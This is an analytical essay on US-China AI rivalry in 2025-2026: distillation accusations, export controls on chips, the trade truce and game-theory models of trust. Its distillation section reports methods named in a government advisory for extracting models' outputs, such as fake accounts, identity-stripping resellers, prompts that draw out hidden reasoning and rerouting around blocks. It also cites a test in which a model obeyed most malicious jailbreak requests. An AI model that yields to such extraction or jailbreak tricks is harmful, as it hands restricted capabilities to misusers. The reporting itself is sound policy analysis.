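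These figures are invented, but Jervis thought the error in the second calculation was common. Officials know their own motives are defensive and assume the rival knows it too, so they see no innocent reason for the rival's reaction. Kydd is less inclined to blame misunderstanding. He thinks governments that learn from evidence should tend to judge each other more accurately over time, so when mistrust lasts for decades, it may be because one of them is untrustworthy.

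### The quarrel over distillation

The dispute that most tested trust in 2026 was about distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes an early case. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train Alibaba's Qwen. They published this work openly in November 2024.

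In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct 16 million exchanges (Defense One, 2026), and OpenAI wrote to members of a House committee about DeepSeek.

The White House took up the complaint on April 23, three weeks before Trump flew to Beijing. In a memorandum, Michael Kratsios, the president's chief science and technology adviser, accused organisations based mainly in China of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" against American models. He promised to share information with American companies and explore ways to hold the culprits accountable. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* discusses the memorandum alongside a bill to authorise sanctions, which a House committee had approved the day before, and a formal message that the State Department later sent to Beijing.

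In July, at talks in the Chinese city of Chengdu, American officials warned that some of the activity could amount to theft of intellectual property. Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against real theft, but promised nothing specific, according to an American official cited by AsiaOne.

The release of Kimi K3 on July 16 greatly intensified the quarrel. Senior officials accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable model, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), but distinguished "legitimate" distillation, which makes smaller and cheaper models, from covert, large-scale extraction. Treasury Secretary Bessent wrote that sanctions and the Entity List would be "on the table", and Trump threatened to block American access to Chinese models, DW reports. Moonshot denied that Kimi K3 owed its performance to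 distillation, according to NDTV's *China Accuses US Of "AI Hegemonism" Amid Row Over Copied Models*. On July 27 MOFCOM, China's commerce ministry, called the threats "AI hegemonism" and said it would take all necessary measures against any action that substantively harmed China's interests.

On September 8, about two weeks before Xi was due in Washington, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the government's cyber security agency published a joint advisory naming six companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* describes the accusations, including which American models each company is accused of using. The agencies describe fake accounts, resellers that strip out identifying information, and prompts that get a model to write out reasoning its owner meant to hide. The agencies say that when a provider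 blocked one route, the operators switched automatically to another. The next day, the ministry promised "resolute countermeasures" if Washington acted against Chinese companies, as Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports.

In the American account, Chinese companies use deception to take what American companies spent billions to develop. The detail about accounts and routing supports the charge of deception, though much of the evidence comes from the companies that lost the data and compete with the accused. How much distillation matters is harder to establish. The agencies call it "the core, not merely a supplement" of how the six companies build models, and an American official told Reuters that it is the main reason Chinese models have caught up. Two people who know the Chinese developers' work disagreed and also credited engineering,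 algorithms, data and model design. A Just Security contributor who wants sanctions conceded in the spring that the public record did not yet show how central distillation was to any particular company.

Beijing says distillation is a neutral technique that everyone uses, and that Washington objects only when Chinese companies do it well. The commerce ministry says many American companies have distilled Chinese models. It also points out that Chinese models came out very soon after the American ones they supposedly copied. The timing is a fair reason to doubt that a whole model came from its newest rival, but it doesn't rule out years of borrowing from earlier ones. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, notes in its translation of the statement, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, that the ministry both denies the distillation and defends it as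 widespread.

The complaint about double standards has some force. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reports that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open models. But Chinese companies publish these models' parameters for anyone to use, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to train competitors. Still, the law seems less clear than the word "theft" suggests, since Anthropic itself proposes that Congress clarify that "distillation attacks" are illegal.

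Beijing's own role matters most for trust in Kydd's sense. The agencies write cautiously that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". If the government knew about its companies' misconduct and let it continue, that would count against it as a partner, but it would be weaker evidence about its intentions than an order would be. Reuters found that official documents encourage distillation in general but do not instruct companies to distil American models.

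The dispute also sustains itself in a way that doesn't depend on misunderstanding. American chip controls make computing power scarce in China, which makes it attractive for Chinese companies to distil expensive American models, asking a hard question once and reusing the answer many times. The resulting progress persuades people in Washington that the controls have loopholes and should be tightened. Anthropic explicitly argues this, and adds that Chinese companies with fewer chips would also find it harder to distil.

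One defence the agencies recommend is for American companies to subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers, without telling them. This might work, but it would add to suspicion by giving any Chinese customer, guilty or not, a reason to doubt an American model's answers.

### Robots, blacklists and an alleged backdoor

The clearest tit-for-tat of 2026 began on June 8, when the Pentagon updated its list of companies that it links to China's military. The update covered 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD, according to Geopolitechs' *Beijing's Calibrated Response to the 1260H Designations*. A listing does not automatically bring sanctions but can lead to them. Two weeks later, China sanctioned 10 American military-related companies. Associated Press' *China hits back at U.S. sanctions on tech giants* (2026) describes this as a response to the list.

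The case of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, comes closest to a textbook security dilemma. On June 30, a Reddit user who had taken the program apart wrote that it contained hidden ways to detect certain network environments. On July 8, China's National Vulnerability Database, run by the industry ministry, warned of a "backdoor" in versions 2.1.91 to 2.1.196 that could send users' locations and identifying details abroad without their consent. Cyber Security News' *Alibaba to Ban Claude Code Over Alleged Embedded Backdoor Risks* (2026) reported that Alibaba would bar the tool from its workplaces from July 10. Alibaba had not confirmed this at the time, but Xiao later treated the ban as fact.

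Anthropic says the code was an experiment in preventing abuse and has since removed it, according to *China Calls Claude Code a Security Risk Amid Deepening Anthropic-Alibaba Dispute* (McCann, 2026). Anthropic had already accused Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign against Claude. If Anthropic's explanation is true, its attempt to detect misuse looked like spying to the people it detected, who had no way to check the company's motives. Beijing has a similar worry about American chips, because licensed shipments must pass through the United States for testing, where someone could tamper with them.

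The database's notice was milder than the word "backdoor" suggests. The Standard's *China issues backdoor security alert over Anthropic's Claude Code* reports that the notice told users to remove the affected versions or upgrade to one without the code. MacCarthy describes a broader instruction to avoid Anthropic's models and expects a wider crackdown. Anthropic does not officially serve China in any case, and Chinese developers reach its models through intermediaries abroad.

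On July 28 Washington, in turn, treated the other side's products as a danger. The Federal Communications Commission, which must approve most devices with a radio before they can be sold in the United States, barred new models of foreign-made mobile robots and remotely connected power inverters from the market. Inverters convert electricity between direct and alternating current in solar installations, batteries and data centres. Officials said that hackers could exploit the devices and that the country depended too much on foreign suppliers.

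The order doesn't mention China, and it covers robots based on whether they qualify as American-made, regardless of the company's nationality. But Chan (2026), in *U.S. bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security*, puts China's share of the world market for humanoid robots at about 85 percent, so Beijing could easily see that the order would hurt Chinese companies. China's foreign ministry called it protectionism. White & Case's *US Federal Communications Commission prohibits new foreign-made power inverters and mobile robots*, a law firm's guide to the order, gives that charge some support, because a company that wants an exemption must submit a plan for moving production to the United States. But the order is narrower than it might have been. Models already approved can stay on sale, and they can receive software updates until at least the start of 2029.

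Xiao calls the year's events a pattern of "reciprocal actions" that could become a cycle of escalation. "Reciprocal" describes the Pentagon list and China's sanctions accurately, but the robot order less so. That order followed similar American rules on drones in December 2025 and routers in March 2026, and would probably have come without any Chinese provocation. The alert about Claude Code grew out of a Reddit post. Some of these steps arose independently from domestic politics, commerce or ordinary security work.

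That weakens the claim that each move caused the next, but the pattern may be just as damaging. Officials who already expect hostility seldom ask whether three unwelcome measures had separate causes. Xiao, like Ryan Hass, thinks that talk of an "AI race" encourages this habit, and adds that it makes anyone who proposes cooperation seem to be making a concession.

### When firmness keeps the peace

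The pattern described so far is an example of what Jervis called the spiral model in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). Two states that mainly want security frighten each other into hostility, and each mistakes the other's fear for aggression. The usual example is Europe before 1914. Firmness makes such a conflict worse, and the remedy is reassurance.

Jervis contrasted this with a deterrence model, usually illustrated by the 1930s. In that model, one state does want to expand and watches for weakness, and war comes because the other states fail to convince it that they are strong and willing to resist. Firmness therefore keeps the peace, while concessions invite new demands. The two models recommend opposite policies, and choosing the wrong one can be disastrous. Jervis did not think either was generally right. Which one applies depends largely on what the rival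 wants, and distrustful governments can't agree on that.

In its paper *2028*, Anthropic argues for firmness. It says that tighter chip controls and action against distillation could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months, and that such a lead in 2028 would be "a powerful deterrent to aggression". It also says that the Communist Party already uses AI to censor, repress minorities and hack foreign governments, and would do more of this with better models. On this view, reassuring the Chinese government would not change its aims, as the deterrence model assumes.

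Anthropic also thinks a close race is more dangerous than the pursuit of a lead, which many people fear will make companies careless. It argues that companies with a rival a few weeks behind will skip safety tests, and that governments will be afraid to regulate them. It cites signs that Chinese developers take fewer precautions. Only three of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. In American government tests, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests that used a common trick for evading safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models.

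The assurance game gives this argument some support. A country two years ahead can pause for six months and still be ahead, so it loses less by holding back alone. If the United States' payoff from holding back alone, *S*, rises from 0 to 1, the trust it needs in order to hold back falls from 2/3 to 1/2.

But the same lead changes China's payoffs in the other direction, because joint restraint would freeze China in second place and so be worth less to it. If China's *R* fell from 4 to 3.2, China would need to be 91 percent sure of American restraint before it held back. If *R* fell below 3, China would not hold back even if it were certain of American restraint. Washington could offset this by sharing the benefits of AI or by promising not to use its lead as a weapon, but Beijing would have to believe the promise.

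Anthropic sells models that compete with Chinese ones and would profit from the restrictions it recommends, which is a reason for caution about its evidence but doesn't refute its argument. *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, published in ChinAI, a newsletter on Chinese AI, accuses the company of asserting its beliefs with unfounded confidence and ignoring contrary evidence.

Bessent expressed a simpler version of the same idea in May, when he said that Washington could talk to Beijing because it was in the lead. He also said that the lead was why the Chinese were interested, and that Washington would put "U.S. values" into AI rules and "roll those out to the world". The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance interprets this as an ambition to write the rules from a position of strength. Chinese officials who share that interpretation have a reason to be wary of the talks.

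The timing of the talks doesn't fit Bessent's claim very well. The two governments held official talks on AI in May 2024 but let them lapse when Trump returned to office. American models were ahead throughout, so a lead was evidently not enough to keep the talks going. In July 2026 Kimi K3 seemed to have nearly closed the gap, yet in September the two sides agreed on a direct line for serious AI incidents. Bessent could reply that the gap had never closed where it mattered most, since the British and American testers found Kimi K3 well behind at hacking.

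### Telling the two models apart

Angry exchanges like those of 2026 are consistent with both a spiral and a failure of deterrence, because an expansionist government and a frightened one would both denounce sanctions and promise countermeasures. The two explanations lead to different predictions about what happens when conditions change.

| What changes | Spiral model | Deterrence model |
|---|---|---|
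| Washington imposes real costs | Beijing retaliates and becomes more hostile | Beijing protests, but the conduct declines |
| Washington makes a costly concession | Beijing makes one in return | Beijing keeps the gain and asks for more |
| The American lead shrinks | Beijing feels safer and relaxes | Beijing becomes bolder and less willing to talk |

The summer of 2026 was a small natural experiment on the last of these. When the American lead appeared to shrink, most of the new threats and restrictions came from Washington. Beijing responded with strong words, and by September it had agreed to the incident line. This pattern is more consistent with fear in Washington than with new confidence in Beijing. But the evidence covers only two months, and a patient rival might have behaved just as mildly while waiting for a bigger advantage.

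Both camps have less evidence about the effect of penalties than they suppose. Distillation apparently continued after the April memorandum, since the September advisory accuses Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, by the middle of the year. This could mean that firmness failed, but Just Security's contributor would answer that nobody had tried it yet, because the memorandum carried no penalty and companies gained a great deal from distilling at almost no cost.

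Deterrence also requires some of the trust that its supporters say is missing. Just Security's contributor favours sanctions that the president may impose but doesn't have to, so that companies that stop distilling can escape them. But a Chinese company that expects to be blacklisted anyway may as well keep distilling, so the threat works only if the company believes that Washington would leave it alone once it stopped.

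Concessions would be the most informative test of a government's intentions, provided they required a real sacrifice. Kydd's example is the end of the Cold War, when Mikhail Gorbachev withdrew troops from Afghanistan and Eastern Europe and accepted a treaty that required the Soviet Union to destroy more missiles than the United States. A government that planned to attack would have been unlikely to give up so much, so the concessions told American leaders something about Soviet intentions. Neither Washington nor Beijing has done anything comparable over AI. Xiao suggests that governments avoid new sanctions just before a dialogue. This would be courteous, but it would reveal little because a government with hostile plans could easily do the same.

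Records of what officials say in private would also help. Historians often wait decades for them, but an American official has already given an account of the Chengdu talks. Beijing publicly called the accusations groundless, but according to this account its officials said privately that they might act against genuine theft. That is more consistent with a government protecting its industry and its pride than with one that has decided to take whatever it can. However, the account comes from only one official, who could not report any action that had followed.

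The two models may also apply to different groups in China. Chinese companies distil American AI models because it saves money, so penalties that made it unprofitable could well reduce it. The government is also concerned about its standing and fears containment, so it might treat the same penalties as proof that Washington meant to hold China back. American AI companies could see from their own account records within months whether distillation had fallen. To detect the government's reaction, Washington would have to watch for retaliation in areas unrelated to distillation.

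## Transactional engagement: bargaining deal by deal

Washington and Beijing kept making deals throughout their quarrels of 2025 and 2026, although neither trusted the other much. This was possible partly because they relied on transactional engagement, which consists of separate, short-term exchanges of concessions. Each side quickly gets what it bargained for, so it needs little confidence in how the other will behave in five years. Critics still think this approach makes conflict more likely. The trade truce and the sale of American chips to China are the best evidence for and against this view.

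### Specific and diffuse reciprocity

In "Reciprocity in International Relations" (1986), the American political scientist Robert Keohane distinguished specific reciprocity, on which such deals rely, from diffuse reciprocity, which they leave out. Under specific reciprocity, particular partners exchange things of equal value in a set order, and each knows exactly what it owes. Under diffuse reciprocity, a state keeps to a generally accepted standard of behaviour and expects others to do the same over time, without checking that every favour is returned.

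US trade policy has used both approaches. Until 1923, the United States usually extended a tariff cut it had given one partner to another only if the second country made a concession in return. It then switched to unconditional most-favoured-nation treatment, under which a cut for one partner automatically applies to all the others.

Keohane saw weaknesses in both kinds of reciprocity. Partners who insist on exact equivalence quarrel about what things are worth, and a single default can start a cycle of retaliation that neither can stop. If they don't track what each side has given, they are easy to cheat.

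Transactional engagement relies on specific reciprocity, but so do many durable treaties. New START, the last nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. Although this was an exact exchange, the treaty was still rule-based cooperation, because the limit lasted for years, applied to weapons that neither side had built yet, and came with inspections and a commission for handling disputes. A transactional deal expires soon, often trades unrelated things, and leaves open anything the negotiators didn't list.

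Ordinary diplomacy involves plenty of bargaining, but diplomats also explain their governments' policies, pass on warnings and help stranded citizens, normally without asking for anything in return. A relationship has become thoroughly transactional when governments demand concessions even for holding a meeting or keeping a phone line open. Relations between the United States and China are mixed by this standard. The AI Dialogue looks like ordinary diplomacy, although Treasury Secretary Bessent represents Washington both there and in the trade truce talks.

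### The confrontation of 2025

The truce ended a confrontation that neither government seems to have planned. An earlier one began in April 2025, when Trump announced sweeping tariffs and China began requiring licences to export seven rare earths, metals used in the strong magnets of electric vehicles, wind turbines and missiles. China refines more than 90 percent of the world's supply, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). Within a week, American duties on Chinese goods had reached 125 percent. Talks in Geneva and London brought most of the tariffs down by the summer.

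Tensions rose again on September 30, when the US Commerce Department published the Affiliates Rule. Until then, the Entity List had covered only the organisations named on it, so a listed company could often buy what it wanted through a subsidiary. The new rule extended the restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed organisations. American officials could see this as closing an obvious loophole, but for Beijing it meant sudden restrictions on thousands of Chinese companies, two weeks after trade talks in Madrid.

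On October 9, China announced its broadest mineral controls yet, covering five more rare earths and processing technology. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) also lists industrial diamonds and lithium battery technology. For the first time, Beijing required licences for goods that foreign factories made with Chinese rare earths. US chip rules had long applied to foreign-made goods in a similar way. The next day, Trump threatened an extra 100 percent tariff from November 1, along with export controls on critical software.

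The first step resembles what RAND called inadvertent escalation, since Commerce Department officials may have thought they were making a routine administrative change to a list. The later steps were deliberate. Each government wanted the other to feel threatened, and each had something the other could not quickly replace.

Trump and Xi met in Busan on October 30 and agreed to a truce. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) lists the terms. The United States suspended the Affiliates Rule and measures against Chinese shipping for a year, and cut its fentanyl-related tariffs by 10 percentage points. China suspended the October controls and its retaliatory tariffs, ended investigations of American chip companies, and promised to stop shipments of certain drug-making chemicals to North America. It also agreed to buy at least 25 million tonnes of American soybeans in each of the next three years.

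Much of the deal only reversed measures the two governments had taken against each other in the previous few weeks. It also combined soybeans, drug chemicals and a rule about the ownership of technology companies, a mix typical of transactional deals.

The two sides described the bargain differently. The White House said that China would issue general licences for rare earths and other minerals, and called this "the de facto removal of controls China imposed since 2023". But, as Global Rift points out, the licensing system of April 2025 stayed in force. It covers dysprosium and terbium, which are needed for the best magnets. Beijing can grant licences freely now and tighten them later without formally ending the suspension. If it did, Washington would accuse China of breaking the deal, and China could answer that it had kept every promise.

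### When the truce expires

The trade truce now expires on January 10, 2027. It was due to end on November 10, 2026, but Bessent announced an extension on September 23 after meeting Vice Premier He Lifeng, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026).

The truce consists of suspensions that each government issues under its own law, rather than a single document, and one suspension has a different end date from the others.

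| Measure | Government | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliates Rule | United States | Suspended through January 10 |
| Rare-earth and related controls of October 2025 | China | Suspended until January 10 |
| Additional 24 percent tariff on American goods | China | Suspended through January 10 |
| Ban on dual-use exports to 16 American organisations | China | Suspended for two months from November 10 |
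| Ban on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States | China | Suspended until January 27 |
| Licences for seven rare earths, from April 2025 | China | In force |

The American date comes from *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. Yicai Global's *China Extends Trade Truce With US by Two Months* (2026) gives China's tariff decision, which leaves a separate 10 percent tariff in place. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) covers the American organisations. Exporters can now apply to the Chinese commerce ministry for licences to sell them dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Wang's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export*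 (2026) gives the later date for gallium and the other metals.

Either government could therefore let one measure lapse as a warning and keep the rest. Ng reports that Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in December, so they have an obvious occasion for another extension.

### Selling chips to China

The chip trade shows the same habits more clearly, because Washington was bargaining over something it had described as a security risk. *Back to the Future*, a July 2025 paper by the research firm Rhodium Group, distinguishes foundational controls from transactional ones. Foundational controls, such as those on chipmaking machines, are meant to hold back China's production for as long as possible. Transactional controls are meant to be traded away, like the restrictions on chip-design software that Washington introduced and then withdrew in 2025.

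It was unclear whether the H20 ban was meant as a bargaining chip. The government told Nvidia to stop selling the chip to China on April 9, the same day it raised tariffs to 125 percent. In July, Nvidia announced that the government had promised it licences, and officials claimed for the first time that the ban had been a bargaining chip from the start. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick suggested that the government had reversed the ban in exchange for rare-earth magnets, though weeks earlier Bessent had told the Senate that there would be "no quid pro quo on chips for rare earths". Nvidia's lobbying may also explain the reversal, since its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had met Trump four days before the announcement. Another possible reason is the argument that sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, or "addicted" to it, in Lutnick's word.

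In August, Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the US government 15 percent of their revenue from such sales in China. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so lawyers doubted that the arrangement was legal. It was also hard to defend as security policy, because a payment to the Treasury does not make a chip less useful to China's armed forces.

That December, Trump went further and offered to let Nvidia sell the H200, a chip with more than six times the H20's processing power on the measure American regulators use, with the government taking 25 percent. The resulting rule dates from January 15, 2026, according to *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, a guide by the law firm Baker McKenzie. Officials had previously presumed that they would refuse such exports, but would now consider them case by case. A separate 25 percent tariff got around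 the ban on export taxes by applying when the chips entered the United States for mandatory testing.

The rule came with many conditions. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, an exporter may send China at most half as much total computing power as it ships to customers in the United States. The buyers can't be military, and Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) explains that they must vet their own customers, including anyone who uses the chips remotely.

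By the Beijing summit in May, the Commerce Department had approved about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy up to 75,000 H200 chips each, or as many as 750,000 in total. According to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, which cites Reuters for these approvals, Nvidia had not delivered any of the chips by late May.

Trump explained that the Chinese "want to develop their own". The Fudan centre doesn't deny this but objects that American officials were blaming the buyers for the effect of American conditions. In its account, Beijing feared tampering during the tests and thought accepting the payment would mean recognising Washington's authority over the supply chain. China was also unlikely to build critical infrastructure on a supply it considered unreliable. That last reason seems the most important, because in eight months Washington had banned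 the H20, allowed it, taxed it and then offered a better chip. A buyer planning a data centre would want to know whether replacement chips would be available in three years, and no American official could credibly promise that they would be.

Rhodium had also noticed that the American policy gives Beijing a perverse incentive to subsidise Huawei. If Washington allows exports of better chips as China's own chips improve, the subsidies can strengthen China's domestic industry and also win further relaxation of American controls.

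### The remote-access rule

Chinese companies could also use American chips by renting them abroad. Requiring a licence to export the chips did not stop a data centre in Malaysia from selling computing time to a customer in Beijing. On May 31, 2026, the Commerce Department reminded exporters that they needed a licence to ship advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, wherever its data centre was, as Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains. Chinese companies could still rent chips from data centres with other owners.

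A rule that took effect on November 19, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, was aimed at this gap. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that an exporter needs a licence if it knows its chips will go into a data centre that provides companies based in China with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", equivalent to roughly 760 H200s. Data centres that work as one count together towards this threshold. Most sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence too. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, or until mid-February, to get one.

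American policy thus allowed approved companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each for use inside China, but required special permission to rent the same companies computing power equivalent to 800 H200s abroad. There is a case for this difference, since officials can attach conditions to a direct sale, and smuggling through South-East Asia was a real problem. Still, a Chinese official could understandably fail to see the principle behind it.

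The administration may have acted mainly for domestic reasons. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI technology* (Tang, 2026) describes pressure from Congress, where the House had already passed a bill on remote access. Huang had also resigned the week before, after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive whose former company allegedly diverted Nvidia chips to China.

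Other details suggest bargaining. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury, which is Bessent's department, and the National Security Council wrote the rule. The 90-day deadline also falls about five weeks after the truce expires, which would leave time to trade the rule for something. But the Treasury may equally have taken charge to keep the rule from wrecking the summit, and the announcement included no demands of Beijing.

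The rule gave Beijing a new grievance without breaking the Busan agreement, whose published terms don't mention remote access. This is a weakness of transactional deals even when both sides keep them. If the two governments had agreed on a general standard, such as no new technology restrictions without consultation, they could have argued about whether the rule violated it.

### How deal-making could raise the risk

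When a government trades away a security measure, others find it harder to believe that its next one is really about security. If Washington calls a control essential and then gives it up in exchange for magnets, Beijing has reason to treat later controls as negotiable. It might then push very hard against one that Washington has no intention of giving up. American officials would see this as an attack on their security, while Chinese officials would think they were bargaining. China has created the same problem by suspending its mineral controls in return for tariff cuts, even though it defends them as a way to keep sensitive materials out of weapons.

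Governments also tend to offer less when they expect an agreement to be short-lived. In the National Committee on American Foreign Policy's *U.S.-China Next Generation Working Group* (2026), Amanda Hsiao of the consultancy Eurasia Group writes that Beijing saw a chance to change American policy on technology and Taiwan but was unlikely to concede much in return, because it expected Washington to go back to competing. Hsiao also warns that relations could become volatile again "at a leader's whim". Trump meant to reassure Xi when he told him in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", but his remark also tied stability to the two leaders, and his term ends in January 2029.

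The most serious objection to transactional engagement is that it rewards coercion. China won the suspension of a rule that American officials had adopted for security reasons by imposing its October controls, and that suspension will have lasted 14 months by January. Trump's tariffs helped him win soybean purchases and action on fentanyl. Both governments could reasonably conclude that threats work and that they should acquire more ways to make them. Hsiao sees this happening and points to new Chinese legal tools for discouraging foreign companies from moving their supply chains out of China.

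These arguments explain why economic crises recur better than they explain how one would become an AI conflict. At the worst point of the 2025 confrontation, neither government is known to have turned to sabotage or force, and both had powerful economic weapons to use instead. The danger would be greater if a government ran out of effective economic weapons, or if a dispute over chips became linked to one over Taiwan.

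### When a truce can hold without trust

A standard result in game theory shows how two governments can keep a deal even though each would like to cheat. In a trade of chips for minerals, each government would most like to receive what the other promised and withhold its own part, unlike in the assurance game, where both sides prefer joint restraint to any other outcome. Suppose the payoffs in each round are as follows, with the American payoff first.

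| | China keeps the deal | China cheats |
|---|---|---|
| United States keeps the deal | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| United States cheats | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If the governments play it once, each does better by cheating, whatever the other does, and both end up with a payoff of 1 instead of 3.

Repetition changes the calculation. Suppose each government keeps the deal until the other cheats, and never cooperates again after that. Let *w* be the weight a government gives to the next round compared with the present one, so that *w* = 0.9 means a payoff next round is worth 90 percent as much as the same payoff now. Keeping the deal forever is worth

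*3 + 3w + 3w² + … = 3 ÷ (1 − w)*

Cheating brings 5 once and then 1 in every later round:

*5 + w + w² + … = 5 + w ÷ (1 − w)*

Keeping the deal is at least as good as cheating when 3 ≥ 5(1 − *w*) + *w*, which simplifies to *w* ≥ 0.5. A government therefore gains nothing by cheating if it values the next round at least half as much as this one.

An election, a spy scandal or a court ruling could also end the truce even if neither government has cheated. Let *s* be the probability that the truce survives from one round to the next, and assume that after a collapse both sides get 1 per round whatever they did before. Each government now has to multiply *w* by *s*, because it benefits from the next round of cooperation only if the truce survives. The condition becomes *w* × *s* ≥ 0.5. If *w* is 0.9, *s* has to be at least 0.5 ÷ 0.9, or about 56 percent.

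This threshold is low. A truce with a 56 percent chance of surviving each round lasts a little over two rounds on average and has only about a 5 percent chance of surviving five in a row. Both governments would still do best to keep it while it lasted. They need only believe that there will probably be another round and that cheating would spoil it, even if they don't think well of each other.

That belief is fragile, however. If Beijing decides that Washington will abandon the truce anyway, it has an incentive to cheat first, and if Washington suspects that Beijing thinks this way, it has the same incentive. Similar reasoning defeats any deal with a definite last round. Both sides cheat in the last round because they have no future cooperation to protect. They then have none to protect in the round before it, and so on back to the start. January 10 is harmless as long as both governments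 regard it as a date for renewal, but it would become much more dangerous if either came to see it as the end of the truce.

Short extensions give a cheating government less time to profit before the other side responds, an advantage that critics tend to miss. If a government discounts a whole year by 10 percent, it discounts two months by less than 2 percent, and the survival rate it needs for each two-month round is about 51 percent. But the two governments also face six deadlines a year, and each is a chance to make threats.

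The model also assumes that cheating is easy to detect. Soybean purchases are easy to check because customs officers count the cargo, but a slow export licence for dysprosium could be a breach or just a backlog. Governments are also more forgiving than the players in the game. Bessent said in September that China was meeting its soybean commitment but falling short on other farm goods, and he extended the truce anyway.

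### The case for dealing without trust

Supporters of transactional engagement can point out that the truce has held through the Pentagon's blacklist, the July dispute over distillation and the American ban on new foreign robots. On November 24, five days after the remote-access rule took effect, China extended its suspension of the ban on gallium and the other metals. Governments caught in an uncontrollable spiral don't usually renew concessions so soon after a new restriction, though Beijing may be waiting until January to respond.

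Hsiao attributes this stability to "multiple rounds of chicken" in 2025, when each government learned how badly the other could damage its economy. Neither wants to repeat the experience. This stability is more reliable than a friendly statement because it doesn't depend on goodwill, but it lasts only as long as both sides remain vulnerable.

Deals can also grow to cover more issues. In September the two governments agreed to discuss tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods and to set up a working group on agriculture, according to The Straits Times' *China says US trade truce extension creates space to advance talks* (2026). A joint Board of Trade held its first meeting on November 13. George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, told Ng that starting with an easy subject such as farm trade could build mutual trust. A standing board is a small step from separate exchanges towards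 rules. Bessent met He Lifeng in September to explore "a bigger deal as opposed to just a series of smaller things", but afterwards he announced a two-month extension of the truce.

In *America First Meets Safety First*, an essay in the online magazine AI Frontiers, Brundage and Werner (2025) argue that a president who cares more about deals than about a liberal world order may find it easier to reach an agreement with Beijing on AI safety. American demands over human rights and other values had long caused friction, and a president who drops them can concentrate on dangers that threaten both countries. They also note that Trump seemed to take the risk of losing control of AI seriously.

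Brundage and Werner published this prediction in April 2025, during the tariff war, and it has proved fairly accurate. Thirteen months later, the two governments agreed to start talks on AI. But the agreement that Brundage and Werner hope for would not itself be transactional. They want Washington to assure Beijing that it has no plans to undermine the Communist Party's authority, and they want commitments that each side can check, probably by tracking the use of computing power. The assurance and the commitments would both have to outlast a president. Trump is not bound by doctrine, which might help him make such promises but gives Beijing little reason to think that his successor would keep them.

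The Chinese proposal for a transactional approach has a similar tension. Sheng (2025), in *A 'New Yalta' for AI Governance?*, describes a two-layer dilemma. Each country loosens its AI rules to compete, which leaves both less safe, and then distrust stops them from fixing the problem even when both can see it. Sheng, a researcher at the University of Hong Kong, recommends a "strategic stability dialogue" that would start from what each leadership wants, including economic revival and political achievements to show at home. The two countries would trade on fair terms and compete mostly in different areas, with China concentrating on applications and the United States on research. They would keep talking when relations were bad, as American and Soviet nuclear negotiators did.

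This proposal is transactional in its motives, because it appeals to interests and does not require shared values. But its structure is closer to diffuse reciprocity, since negotiators who promise to keep meeting whatever happens can no longer demand concessions in return for each meeting. The proposed division of labour also looks less realistic than it did in 2025, if Cai is right that the two countries' approaches to AI are converging.

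### Who gains from the delay

In Washington, the main objection to the truce is that it gives China time. While the Affiliates Rule is suspended, subsidiaries of blacklisted companies can keep buying American technology. Chinese chipmakers can improve their products, and Beijing keeps its hold over rare earths to use later. Critics think selling advanced chips to China would make matters worse. The president approved sales of the H200, but Secretary of State Marco Rubio said after the Beijing summit that it would be "dumb" to sell America's cutting-edge technology to "a country that could reverse engineer it and leapfrog it".

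The suspension of the rule is a real drawback. The argument about chip sales is weaker so far, because Beijing has been reluctant to buy the chips Washington offered. The truce also did not stop the administration from restricting remote access in November.

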